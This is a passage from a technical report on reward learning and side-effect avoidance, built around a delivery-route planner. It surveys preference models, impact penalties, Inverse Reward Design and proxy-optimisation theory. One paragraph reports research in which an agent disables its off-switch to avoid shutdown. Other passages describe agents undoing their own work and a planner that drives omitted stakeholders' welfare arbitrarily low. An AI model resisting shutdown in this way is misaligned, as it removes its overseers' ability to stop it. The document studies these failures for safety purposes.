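On ordinary days the log-odds are 1.5. On days when A is six minutes faster, the dispatcher chooses B 62.2% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.5. Two extra minutes lower the log-odds by 1, so the slope is 0.5 and the residual gap is 4 + 1.5/0.5 = 7. Alternatively, the company could look for the written gap at which the dispatcher picks each route half the time, which is 7 minutes whatever the slope. In a larger system, the algorithm can learn a coefficient for the written part alongside the residual, then divide the residual by it. All three methods assume that the written minutes are accurate and that the dispatcher is equally consistent on both kinds of day.

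Simulated experiments can hide this problem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted their correction with a slope of 1 and generated the simulated answers with the same model. Performance in their gridworld test fell when they used a noisier rater, whose answers correspond to a slope of 0.5. If the fit still assumed a slope of 1, part of the drop may have come from the correction being on the wrong scale, as well as from the additional wrong answers.

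How often people prefer one response to another can also be a poor guide to how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the corrected version in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. They proved that no algorithm can always pick the language model a developer would most prefer if it uses only data on which response people chose, because such data doesn't settle trade-offs between prompts.

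Their remedy is to ask how much an improvement is worth. Five people gave over 25,000 judgements of what they would pay to replace one answer with another, and reported that this took about 6–10% longer per item than just choosing. On held-out pairs, a model trained on the amounts had a squared error 56% lower than one trained on the choices. This shows that the amounts contain a consistent signal. The result is weaker evidence that the amounts measure real importance, because the test scored both models on predicting amounts, and nobody had to pay what they stated.

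For the delivery planner, the equivalent question is how many extra minutes the dispatcher would accept to use B instead of A. The answer is already in minutes, the unit of the written cost. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's answers by their standard deviation to make answers comparable across people, but a company learning a residual should skip this step, because the answers would no longer be in minutes.

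The slope may also differ from pair to pair. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds as the reward gap multiplied by the rater's attention to that pair, plus a default, which is a tendency to pick one option regardless of its merits. The dispatcher's log-odds of 1.5 fit a gap of 3 with attention of 0.5 and no default. They also fit a gap of −2 with the same attention and a default of 2.5, which would mean that A is the better route and the dispatcher chooses B out of habit. The paper proves that suitable defaults can make any set of rewards fit the answers. More answers, a larger network or a Bayesian prior cannot resolve this without restrictions that separate reward from attention and defaults.

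Some defaults are easy to remove. Shen and colleagues showed each pair to their simulated judges in both orders and kept only the choices that agreed, which removes a preference for whichever option comes first. A preference for a familiar road would remain after this check. Varying the written gap would still reveal the slope, but a steady habit of choosing B would enter the residual as extra minutes.

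### Stated and unstated objectives

Stuart Armstrong described a related problem in *Extending the stated objectives*, a forum post dated 13 January 2016 on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. In his example, a passenger tells an automated car to reach the airport as fast as possible. Travel time is a *stated objective*, and the passenger's survival is an *unstated objective*. Stated objectives correspond to the specified part, and unstated ones to the residual. Armstrong's *free variables*, such as the level of carbon dioxide in the air, matter to people only through some of their effects.

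Armstrong suggested keeping the stated objectives as constraints and using inverse reinforcement learning to infer the rest from human behaviour. He identified two problems with this.

Good examples may share a trait by accident. Every successful trip to the airport emits carbon dioxide, so an algorithm trained only on successful trips might learn that emissions are desirable. Armstrong proposes including bad trips as well. Those also produce emissions, which suggests that emissions aren't what makes a trip good. He adds that the algorithm needs some information about how bad a bad trip is, since a driver who made a mistake was not trying to kill the passengers. Comparisons avoid part of this difficulty because the rejected option only has to be worse than the chosen one.

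Bad examples do not always help. Suppose B is the only route that passes a bakery, and the algorithm explains the dispatcher's preference for B over A with a bonus of 7 for bakeries. The estimated rewards are then −30 for A, −27 for B and −40 for C, while the true ones are −39, −36 and −40. Both sets rank B first, A second and C last, so labelling A as a bad example supports the bakery theory as much as the true one. Route D from the earlier table is a more useful example. It has no bakery, and its true reward of −33 makes it better than B, but under the bakery theory its estimated reward is −32, five minutes worse than B's. The algorithm needs examples, good or bad, for which the accidental trait and the real reason lead to different rankings.

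Armstrong's other problem concerns objectives that never vary in the data. If no recorded trip includes a fatal crash, or a detour to avoid one, the algorithm cannot learn that survival matters. Shen and colleagues prove more generally that when a combination of weights makes no difference to any pair that people compared, the answers provide no direct information about it, and any conclusion about it comes from the prior. Even a thousand comparisons of A with B measure only the gap between those two. Their radiology task has 29 quality scores, so if nothing else restricted the relative weights, determining them would take at least 28 independent contrasts, even if the choice probabilities were known exactly.

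Armstrong proposes asking people about candidate objectives, or collecting real or hypothetical examples from very different environments chosen by people or the AI. Asking works best for simple objectives that somebody has already thought of. A dispatcher can say how long a detour is worth taking to keep a fire exit clear, but a short list of questions won't capture what makes a neighbourhood pleasant to live in. Armstrong makes the same distinction between a beating heart, which is simple to ask about, and good health, which is not.

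New environments are better for complicated objectives because people can react to a whole situation without naming what matters in it. They also cost more, and a company can't stage a fatal crash to see how people react. Asking about hypothetical cases is safer, but the answers depend on how well people predict their own reactions.

A Bayesian method can at least show which weights remain uncertain. In simulations that satisfied their model's assumptions, Shen and colleagues' 90% intervals contained the true value about 89% of the time, with only 10 or 25 comparisons. For the delivery company, such a method could show that the feedback had provided no information about the cost of driving past a school, but only if someone had listed schools as a feature.

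### Where people compared behaviour

Feedback constrains the residual only for the behaviour it covers. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that Bradley-Terry estimates for a fixed set of options have a common scale only if comparisons connect the options to one another. If dispatchers compare city routes only with city routes and rural routes only with rural routes, their answers don't determine how disturbance in the city compares with disturbance in the countryside. A neural network will still give a figure for the difference, but that figure comes from how the network generalises.

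The problem remains even when the model fits the covered region well. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* gives the example of inferring people's taste in drinks without knowing the weather. Customers want cold drinks on warm days, so the model may attribute this preference to another feature that correlates with temperature, or move its estimates of the drinks' values closer together to account for the variation. It can predict past purchases well and still get the values wrong.

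Steinhardt also describes fitting a straight line to part of a curve. Suppose the disturbance from n early vans on one street is n² minutes, and the company has data for one, two and three vans. The best straight line is within 0.7 minutes of the true value at all three points, but for eight vans it predicts about 29 minutes when the true figure is 64. More data on one to three vans would not help. Steinhardt suggests judging a model by its predictions across many different situations, although he says it is less clear how to train for this, because the alternative situations are usually unobserved.

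A planner is likely to leave the covered region because it is meant to improve on current practice. If its residual underestimates the harm from sending all the vans down one street, the planner rates that plan too favorably and chooses it.

Collecting feedback on each new policy can correct a residual that underestimates a route's disturbance, since the planner tries the route and people object. It is less effective when the residual overestimates the disturbance, because the planner then avoids the route and nobody gets to compare it with others. Lowering the worse option's reward, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do, at least avoids making untried routes look relatively worse.

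Restricting the planner to routes people have already compared would be safer, but the company would never discover D. A reasonable compromise is to let the planner propose a new route, have people compare it with the current one in a simulation or a short trial, and update the residual before sending a whole fleet on it.

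## Side effects the specification does not mention

Waking residents at dawn is a *negative side effect*. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) uses this term for undesired effects of a system's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones.

A side effect differs from failure at the task. The company soon hears about it if the planner sends a parcel to the wrong address, but the company's own figures look fine if the van delivers everything on time and wakes people along its route. Designers find side effects harder to anticipate because the task still gets done.

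A side effect also differs from an intended cost. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both actions are irreversible, but the first robot could have gone around the vase, while the second had to break the eggs. For the delivery planner, driving minutes are like the eggs, because the experts knew about them and gave them a weight in its objective.

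Some side effects come from a gap in the model of how the world responds, rather than in the objective. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe automated cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The cars' objective of not hitting obstacles was right, but they had no information that edging forward would make the birds move, so a residual cost would not have fixed the problem.

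*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* defines side effects more broadly, counting both good and bad changes in the real world. The difference matters for methods that penalise change in general, because they can also discourage changes people would welcome.

### Capping the sacrifice

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, learn a penalty for side effects from feedback. They use a *lexicographic* ranking, which puts the assigned task ahead of the penalty, rather than adding the penalty to the task cost. The planner may do worse on the task than the best possible policy by up to an amount called the *slack*, and it uses this allowance to minimize the penalty. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates slack with a traveller who is willing to arrive at most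 20% later than the fastest route allows.

The planner first solves the task alone. Let Q(s, a) be the long-run specified cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally for the task afterwards. With slack δ, the planner keeps an action only if

Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a′) ≤ (1 − γ)δ

where the minimum covers all actions a′ available in that state. It then minimises the penalty using only the actions it has kept. Each step gives up at most (1 − γ)δ, and the discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the whole policy gives up at most δ. With γ = 0.9, five extra minutes a day correspond to a slack of 50 discounted minutes.

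The choice among the three original routes depends on the daily allowance as follows, assuming the planner has learned each route's disturbance correctly.

| Slack per day | Routes allowed | Planner picks | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | A | A | 39 |
| 5 minutes | A, B | B | 36 |
| 10 minutes | A, B, C | C | 40 |

Five minutes of slack gives the right answer, but ten gives a worse result than none. With ten, the planner takes route C, spending six more minutes to remove a disturbance worth two minutes.

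This is a real risk with the procedure that Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) use to set the slack in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*. Their algorithm solves the task twice, once with every action and once without the actions that have side effects. It sets the slack to the difference in cost, which is the smallest slack that allows the planner to avoid side effects altogether. For the delivery planner, the slack would be 40 − 30 = 10 minutes, so the planner would choose route C. The researchers acknowledge that the planner will use up the whole slack for even a minimal reduction in side effects. If no solution is free of side effects, the algorithm returns an infinite slack and a person has to set the value.

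The method's main attraction is that the two objectives can have different units, such as the time a robot takes to push a box and the cost of cleaning the rug it crosses. The company also gets a firm limit on the extra driving time. But choosing a slack still means trading minutes against disturbance. On a day when A is six minutes faster than B, a five-minute slack makes the planner choose A, although B is still better by one minute overall. If A's disturbance were 1 and B's were 0, the same slack would make the planner accept four extra minutes of driving to avoid disturbance worth one minute.

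Slack can work well when the priority is leaving room for a second objective. In *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022), a household robot had to monitor something, avoid a region and reach a goal. The robot incurred the penalty for the region when monitoring had no slack, but with some slack it went around the region on its way to the goal. However, the approach is a poor fit for safety-critical effects because the task always comes first.

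### Learning the penalty

The 2022 experiments used two simulated tasks on 15 × 15 grids. In one, a robot pushed a box across surfaces it could dirty, with a penalty of 5 for mild and 10 for severe damage. In the other, a car could splash pedestrians when it drove fast through puddles. The learner fitted a random forest to the feedback, averaging the predictions of many decision trees.

Corrections needed the fewest samples. Asking for exact penalties in randomly chosen situations, or asking whether an action was acceptable, also reduced side effects substantially after 500 queries. Demonstrations were less reliable because they contained no information about places the demonstrator did not visit. Approval was less useful when every path to the goal caused some damage, because a strict rater rejected mild and severe damage alike and the learner could not tell which was worse.

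The rules for interpreting feedback can also introduce errors. After a correction, the learner assumes that every action except the suggested one is unacceptable in that state. If a driver corrects action A to action B, the learner also treats action C as harmful, even if C disturbs nobody.

The estimated slacks were usually at most 15% of the task's cost, and Saisubramanian and colleagues used 15% when side effects were unavoidable. For the delivery planner, a 15% slack would be 4.5 minutes, just enough to allow B. The match is a coincidence, but it suggests that a modest percentage may be a more sensible starting point than the slack needed to remove every side effect.

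All of this depends on the learner having the right features. When the researchers removed surface type from the box-pushing robot's features, it performed worse because the same action seemed harmful in some places and harmless in others. More feedback would not have solved this problem, since the remaining features could not explain the difference.

### Choosing what to ask

Different kinds of feedback have different strengths, so a system could choose among several. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a method that decides both where to ask for feedback and in what form. The forms include approval, corrections, rankings, demonstrations and the direction of a person's gaze. With an approval or correction, people can also indicate how severe the side effect is.

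The algorithm groups states with similar features and samples some from each group, taking more from groups where the latest feedback differed most from the model's earlier predictions, measured by KL divergence. It then chooses a form of feedback based on how informative that form has been, how likely the person is to provide it and how much effort it takes, with a bonus for forms it has rarely tried. After each round, the algorithm retrains a classifier that labels every action as having no side effect, a mild one or a severe one. It repeats this process until the budget for questions runs out.

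Anand and Saisubramanian describe their selection rule as choosing the form with the highest information gain, but their formula divides by that quantity, which would favour forms with a low gain. Anyone implementing the method should check which version the code uses.

The planner gives the three labels penalties of 0, 5 and 10 and adds them to the task cost with a weight of 1. This method therefore drops the slack and directly sets the trade-off between side effects and task cost. In the navigation task, where each move adds 1 to the task cost, a severe side effect counts the same as ten extra moves.

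In four simulated tasks, the method matched or beat the other ways of choosing questions at reducing side effects. Avoiding side effects also made the tasks take longer. The table gives average task costs for three of the four tasks.

| Task | Ignoring side effects | Adaptive querying | Knowing the true penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| City navigation | 36.1 | 49.2 | 51.4 |
| Avoiding vases | 36.0 | 63.0 | 54.5 |
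| Pushing a box | 39.8 | 46.2 | 44.6 |

Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that the method does not substantially affect task performance, but I think increases of 36% and 75% in the first two tasks are substantial. In the vase task, the method also had a higher cost than an agent with the true penalties, so it may have been more cautious than necessary.

The fourth task was the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road and a collision sends it backwards. Adaptive querying cut the average cost from 61,661 to 1,727. Freeway is a less useful test of side effects because collisions also delay the assigned task, so even an agent rewarded only for crossing quickly would benefit from avoiding them.

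As in the MEREQ experiments, the designer had already listed the features that mattered. In the navigation task, these were the surface and the presence of a puddle, which gave only three combinations. The simulated people also answered immediately and accurately.

In the most recent version, Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues (2026) present more evidence from people, gathered in a pilot study with 12 participants in a simulated gridworld and then a study with 30 participants and a physical robot arm. In their example task, the arm moves an object to a bin without hitting other objects. They report that adaptive selection also obtained informative feedback and sped up learning with the physical robot.

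### Penalising change in general

An *impact penalty* needs no feedback about particular side effects. It discourages the system from changing its surroundings more than necessary, on the assumption that people have already arranged those surroundings roughly as they like them. Krakovna and colleagues write the total reward as

r(s, a) − β d(current state; baseline state)

where d measures how far the current state is from a *baseline*, such as the state that would have resulted if the system had done nothing. The weight β sets how much this deviation matters.

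Their measure, *relative reachability*, is based on what the system can still do. Let R(x; y) be how easily it can get from state x to state y. This equals 1 if it is already there and falls with the number of steps needed, or, in the undiscounted version, equals the chance of ever getting there. With s for the current state and b for the baseline,

d(s; b) = average over all states y of max( R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

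The penalty is the average loss of reachability across states, and making some states easier to reach does not offset losses for others. Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, while moving a chair that the robot can move back incurs no penalty in the undiscounted version.

Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to distinguish small from large damage. An earlier approach only checked whether the system could return to the baseline, so it penalized breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability improves on this, but its penalty barely grows after the first several vases. If a robot can break any number of vases in a room, each broken vase halves the number of states it can still reach. The undiscounted penalty after k broken vases is therefore 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten. Breaking another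 ninety adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps using human feedback, which would bring back some of the work the penalty was meant to save.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use a different measure, *attainable utility preservation*. They give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalise actions that change how well it could do on them. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the best long-run reward under auxiliary function i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing, the agent receives

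R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The weight λ does the same job as β. The denominator stops the penalty from depending on the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

The auxiliary rewards can be random. Turner and colleagues used 30 by default, but five were enough in their tests. Their explanation is that many goals depend on the same things. Spilled paint gets in the way of any goal that needs a clean floor, so an agent that stays able to achieve a few arbitrary goals will often stay able to achieve the one people had in mind.

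### The problem of the baseline

The choice of baseline can make a safety measure cause harm. Suppose a robot crosses a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has a reason to take the sushi off the belt (*interference*), because the starting state becomes unreachable once the customer eats it.

If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot never acted, the robot has no reason to touch the sushi, but it may undo its own work, which is called *offsetting*. When its task is to rescue a vase from the end of a belt, the vase breaks in the baseline, so the robot can collect its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to bring the world closer to the baseline.

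The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing for just that step. The table shows results for discounted relative reachability under each baseline, where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the undesired behaviour.

| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sushi alone | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
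| Rescue the vase and leave it safe | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
| Push a box without trapping it in a corner | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

In two of the three tests, a penalty with the wrong baseline did worse than no penalty. The good scores are somewhat optimistic because Krakovna and colleagues chose β separately for each test using the true performance, which a designer wouldn't know.

Turner and colleagues also found that penalising only losses doesn't discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch, because avoiding shutdown increases what the agent can do. Attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well, and an agent using it left the switch alone when it could simulate what would happen several steps later. Without that simulation, the agent disabled the switch because the effect of doing so wasn't visible after one step.

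Penalising gains also discourages useful changes. Turner and colleagues' agent never reached its goal when λ was above 1, because reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero. This made the penalty λ, which was larger than the reward of 1 for finishing.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes several difficulties that stepwise inaction does not solve. One is that people sometimes want an agent to offset the effects of its actions. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again so that the wind does not knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the robot incurs a penalty for the expected breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door later, so it has no incentive to close it.

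Inaction is also a bad standard for judging other actions when doing nothing is dangerous. If a driver does nothing on a motorway, for example, the car will probably crash. Where small actions have large, unpredictable consequences, almost everything the system does looks like a big change. A strong penalty then stops the system from acting at all, while a weak one may fail to prevent real harm.

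These problems arise because impact penalties measure distance from a baseline without any information about which changes are bad. *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls such penalties too "syntactic" because they don't distinguish good changes, such as a customer eating sushi, from bad ones, such as a vase breaking. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* addresses interference by rewarding the agent for remaining able to do possible future tasks, but only those that would have been achievable by default, and someone still has to decide which future tasks to include.

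For the delivery planner, undiscounted relative reachability would miss the most important side effect, which is disturbing residents. Residents go back to sleep and loading bays become free again, so the van can still reach the same states afterwards. Attainable utility preservation could penalize the disturbance, but only if the model includes the residents and the auxiliary rewards depend on them. Impact penalties are better suited to a robot that might break something than to a van that disturbs people slightly every morning.

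### Reading the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. In its example, a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The designer tests it on maps with grass and dirt, but the robot then encounters lava. The written reward doesn't sensibly account for lava, so a robot that follows it literally will drive straight through.

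Like Jeon and colleagues, they treat the written reward as evidence of what people want, but only for the situations the designer considered. Let v be the written weights on the features, w a candidate for the true weights, and φ(v) the average features of the behaviour that v produces in the test environment. The assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them:

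P(v | w) ∝ exp( β w · φ(v) )

Here β is how reliably the designer finds a good reward, not the penalty weight from before. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) · exp( β w · φ(v) ) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. If two candidates for the true weights differ only in the value of lava, and the test environment has no lava, the written reward gives no reason to prefer either of them.

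In the delivery example, suppose the true weight on disturbance is either 0 or −1, with equal prior probability, and the experts could have written either. They wrote 0. If they tested the planner on an industrial estate where no route disturbed anyone, both written rewards would have led to the same route. Their choice of 0 is therefore no evidence about the true weight, and the probabilities stay at 50% each.

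Now the planner moves to the town. Averaging over the possible weights would treat the disturbance as half as bad as it really is, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more cautious rule. They draw a set of weights from the posterior and choose the trajectory ξ whose worst result is best:

choose ξ to maximise min over sampled w of w · φ(ξ)

If both weights are in the sample, the worst-case costs are 39 for A, 36 for B and 40 for C, so the planner picks B without any feedback about residents. But if the sample also contains a weight of −5, the worst-case costs become 75, 44 and 40, and the planner picks C. The choice depends on the most pessimistic weight the designer thought worth considering.

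The worst case can also depend on where a feature's zero point is set, because a reward is only meaningful relative to some alternative. The calculation above measures disturbance relative to the industrial estate, where it is zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points, and the average features from the training environment worked best in their tests.

The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. The method largely avoided the lava, but the literal planner often drove into it. The method also worked when the robot had no lava detector and had to plan from 50 raw sensor readings. Results were much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for the target and lose the information that the square was unusual.

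### When the experts tested the wrong reward

Inverse Reward Design assumes that the written reward worked in the training environment, where the experts designed it. Krakovna and colleagues note that the method does not prevent side effects when the reward was already wrong there.

Suppose the experts had tested the delivery planner in the town itself and approved the written cost, which leads to route A. With β = 1, experts who wanted a weight of −1 would have written 0 only about 5% of the time, because writing 0 makes the true result three minutes worse. Experts who wanted 0 would have written it 98% of the time. The posterior probability that disturbance doesn't matter is therefore about 95%, even though it does matter.

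The cautious rule might still lead the planner to the right choice, B, but only by luck. One weight of −1 in the sample would be enough, and a sample of 20 weights has about a 61% chance of including at least one. A higher β, meaning more trust in the experts, would lower that chance.

The derivation by Cao and colleagues earlier in the report used the same σ, the likely size of the experts' error, everywhere. Inverse Reward Design in effect makes σ small in the situations the experts tested and large elsewhere. That seems a better description of expertise, provided the experts checked the results and did not just approve a route that looked fast.

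The method's cautious planner avoids anything unfamiliar, good or bad, so it would stay away from an unexpected pot of gold as well as from lava. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. The inference also takes a lot of computation because it involves solving planning problems, and it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the available features.

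### An effect nobody foresaw

The methods ask different things of people, and they respond differently to a harm that nobody had in mind.

| Method | What people have to provide | Response to an unforeseen effect |
|---|---|---|
| Learned penalty with slack | Feedback, relevant features and a slack | No response until feedback covers it |
| Impact penalty | A baseline and a weight, sometimes auxiliary rewards | Avoids it from the start if it reduces the system's options |
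| Inverse Reward Design | The written reward, the test environment and a set of possible rewards | Avoids it if it comes with unfamiliar features |

Suppose a new route crosses an old bridge that heavy vans gradually crack. A learned penalty would help only after somebody noticed and reported the cracks. An impact penalty could keep the vans off the bridge from the first day if the model predicted the damage. If the experts had tested the planner only in places without bridges, Inverse Reward Design would make it avoid the old bridge, but also a sound new one.

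A learned penalty is a better choice than an impact penalty when the side effect is waking residents. The harm is repeated and recoverable, so people can report it before it becomes serious, and the company needs to know how much the harm matters, not just that something has changed. Impact penalties also have another gap here. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* that preserving the agent's own abilities is not enough and that designers need to consider effects on others explicitly.

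A company could start with an impact penalty or a cautious planner, then relax it for effects that people have had a chance to judge. Krakovna and colleagues also suggest combining an impact penalty with human oversight to reduce the feedback needed. I think combining methods is more promising than relying on any one of them, although the company would still need to set the weights carefully to avoid penalising the same harm twice.

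None of these methods works if the system has no information related to the harm. In that case, it may be easier to change the surroundings than the objective. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021), a person looks at examples of the system's behaviour and chooses a modification, such as moving a rug out of a robot's path. The best modification is the one that reduces harm the most after subtracting its cost, as long as the system's performance on its task worsens by no more than an agreed amount.

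For the delivery company, this might mean laying a quieter surface on route A. If that cut the disturbance from 9 minutes to 2, A's true total would fall to 32 minutes, less than B's 36. The planner could then keep using its original objective and still make the right choice, as long as the surface cost less than the value of the four minutes it saved each day.

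## Stakeholders whose objectives are missing

A stakeholder is anyone affected by a system's decisions, consulted or not. Leaving out a stakeholder does limited damage when the system has few options. With three routes to choose from, the delivery planner can cause residents at most nine minutes' worth of disturbance a day. If the company also lets it choose departure times, speeds and parking spots, the planner will take every option that saves a second of driving, however much it bothers residents. The harm to residents therefore tends to grow as the planner gets better at reducing driving time.

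### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this kind of loss can become arbitrarily large. Their model describes the world by L attributes, such as fast deliveries and quiet streets, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. The attributes share a limited resource, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where s is the list of attribute levels and C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum level. The person gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

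The first proof shows that if the state of the world eventually stops changing, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were any higher, the robot could still lower it slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy.

Their main theorem shows that optimising an incomplete proxy can drive utility arbitrarily low if, for every utility level u, the set of possible states worth at least u is closed and bounded. This condition roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. When it holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any u, a low enough floor on an omitted attribute guarantees that the robot eventually leaves the person at u or worse, whichever optimisation algorithm it uses. The condition is also necessary, because without it the robot can fully optimise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps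 returning to an acceptable level.

An example with two attributes shows the effect. Let x be the level of service to customers and y the level of quiet for residents, with x + y ≤ 0 because both depend on the same streets. A negative level means worse than usual. The cost of poor service is 2⁻ˣ and the cost of noise is 2⁻ʸ, but the planner's objective contains only x.

| Service x | Quiet y | Customers' cost | Residents' cost | Total cost |
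|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3 | 8 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | 0.1 | 8 | 8.1 |
| 10 | −10 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The planner first cuts the total from 8.1 to 2. But nothing in its objective makes it stop there, and each further unit of service doubles the residents' cost.

The result depends mostly on the assumption of a low floor. The shared resource gives the planner a reason to reduce quiet, and the floor limits how far it can go. With a floor of −1, the planner would stop at a total cost of 2.5, which is much better than where it started. The result also depends on diminishing returns. If a unit of service were always worth exactly a unit of quiet, the planner could trade one for the other without changing the total.

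Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system starts with the attributes at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and optimizes a proxy that covers only the first two. It could pass through the best state, where all four are at 5 and utility is 20, but it would end with the first two at about 7.1 and the others at 0, for a utility of 14.1. The example illustrates how utility can rise and then fall, but not the unlimited loss. The sum of squares rises with an attribute only when that attribute is positive, so the example fits the model only if no attribute can fall below zero.

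For a real system, the theorem is a reason to ask how badly off the omitted people could become and whether the system could cause that outcome. A planner with three fixed routes can do only limited harm, but one that controls a whole city's traffic might do a great deal.

### What the model implies about remedies

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups this paper with work on limiting how strongly a system optimises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies. One is to hold every omitted attribute at its current level. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but no such gain may be possible. In the first row of the table, the streets are already fully used, so a planner can't improve service without reducing quiet. It is also hard to hold attributes fixed when nobody has listed them, which is the problem that the impact penalties in the previous section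 are meant to address.

The other remedy is to update the proxy as the world changes. A person facing a worst-case robot can do no better than switch it off immediately, because it might destroy a lot of quiet for a tiny gain in service. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an omitted attribute only when doing so increases the proxy. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the extra utility from a small increase in the attribute, divided by the extra resource that increase uses. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, then small enough improvements in the proxy also improve true utility.

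At the start of the example, service is 64 times as sensitive as quiet, so it makes sense to let the planner improve service. The person should stop the planner at the best state, where the two sensitivities are equal. With more attributes, the person would keep replacing the proxy, and utility would keep improving as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough between updates. If the two remedies are combined, so that the proxy always contains the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot holds the rest fixed, the process converges to the best possible state.

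These results assume that the person notices what happens to every attribute and cares about it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a single person and leave combining several people's preferences to future work. A manager who updates the planner every week still won't protect residents' sleep if the manager doesn't care about it.

### Adding other people's welfare

One way to bring residents in is to add their costs to the objective. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, do this for another driver on the road. The car minimises

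own cost + λ · max( 0, other driver's cost − other driver's cost in an alternative scenario )

The second term measures inconvenience, and λ is its weight. The car gets no bonus for making the other driver better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues consider three alternatives, in which the car is absent, does everything it can to help, or carries on as before. In a simulation where a person wanted to turn right in front of the car, the car gave way under the first two alternatives and went first under the third.

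Using the third alternative can leave existing harm uncounted. If the delivery van took route A yesterday and residents' costs count only when they exceed yesterday's, then A has no courtesy cost today, and the planner chooses it again. If the alternative is no van at all, the courtesy costs of the three routes are 9, 2 and 0, and with a λ of 1 the planner chooses B.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether human drivers are courteous. They used inverse reinforcement learning to fit two cost functions to 100 recordings of drivers changing lanes to the left on Interstate 80 in California. Both cost functions included speed, comfort, progress towards the new lane and distance from other cars, but only one included courtesy. On another 53 recordings, the one with courtesy produced paths that were significantly closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind.

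This is good evidence that the term helps predict driving, but weaker evidence about drivers' motives, because they may also leave room to avoid being hit from behind. It also doesn't establish the right value of λ. Sun and colleagues warn that a weight learned from human drivers might not be the one we want a car to use.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, extend the idea to any number of others. When the system finishes its task in state s′, it receives an additional reward of

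γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Each V is a possible value function, which gives the long-run reward that someone else can expect from s′ onwards, and P(V) is its probability. The "caring coefficient" α₂ sets how much this expected reward counts, and α₁ multiplies the system's own reward. A related version, for cases where everyone acts at the same time, adds other people's rewards at every step.

They tested that version in a gridworld where two agents each had to build a box in a factory with only one key. The first agent learned its policy, while the second followed fixed rules.

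| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

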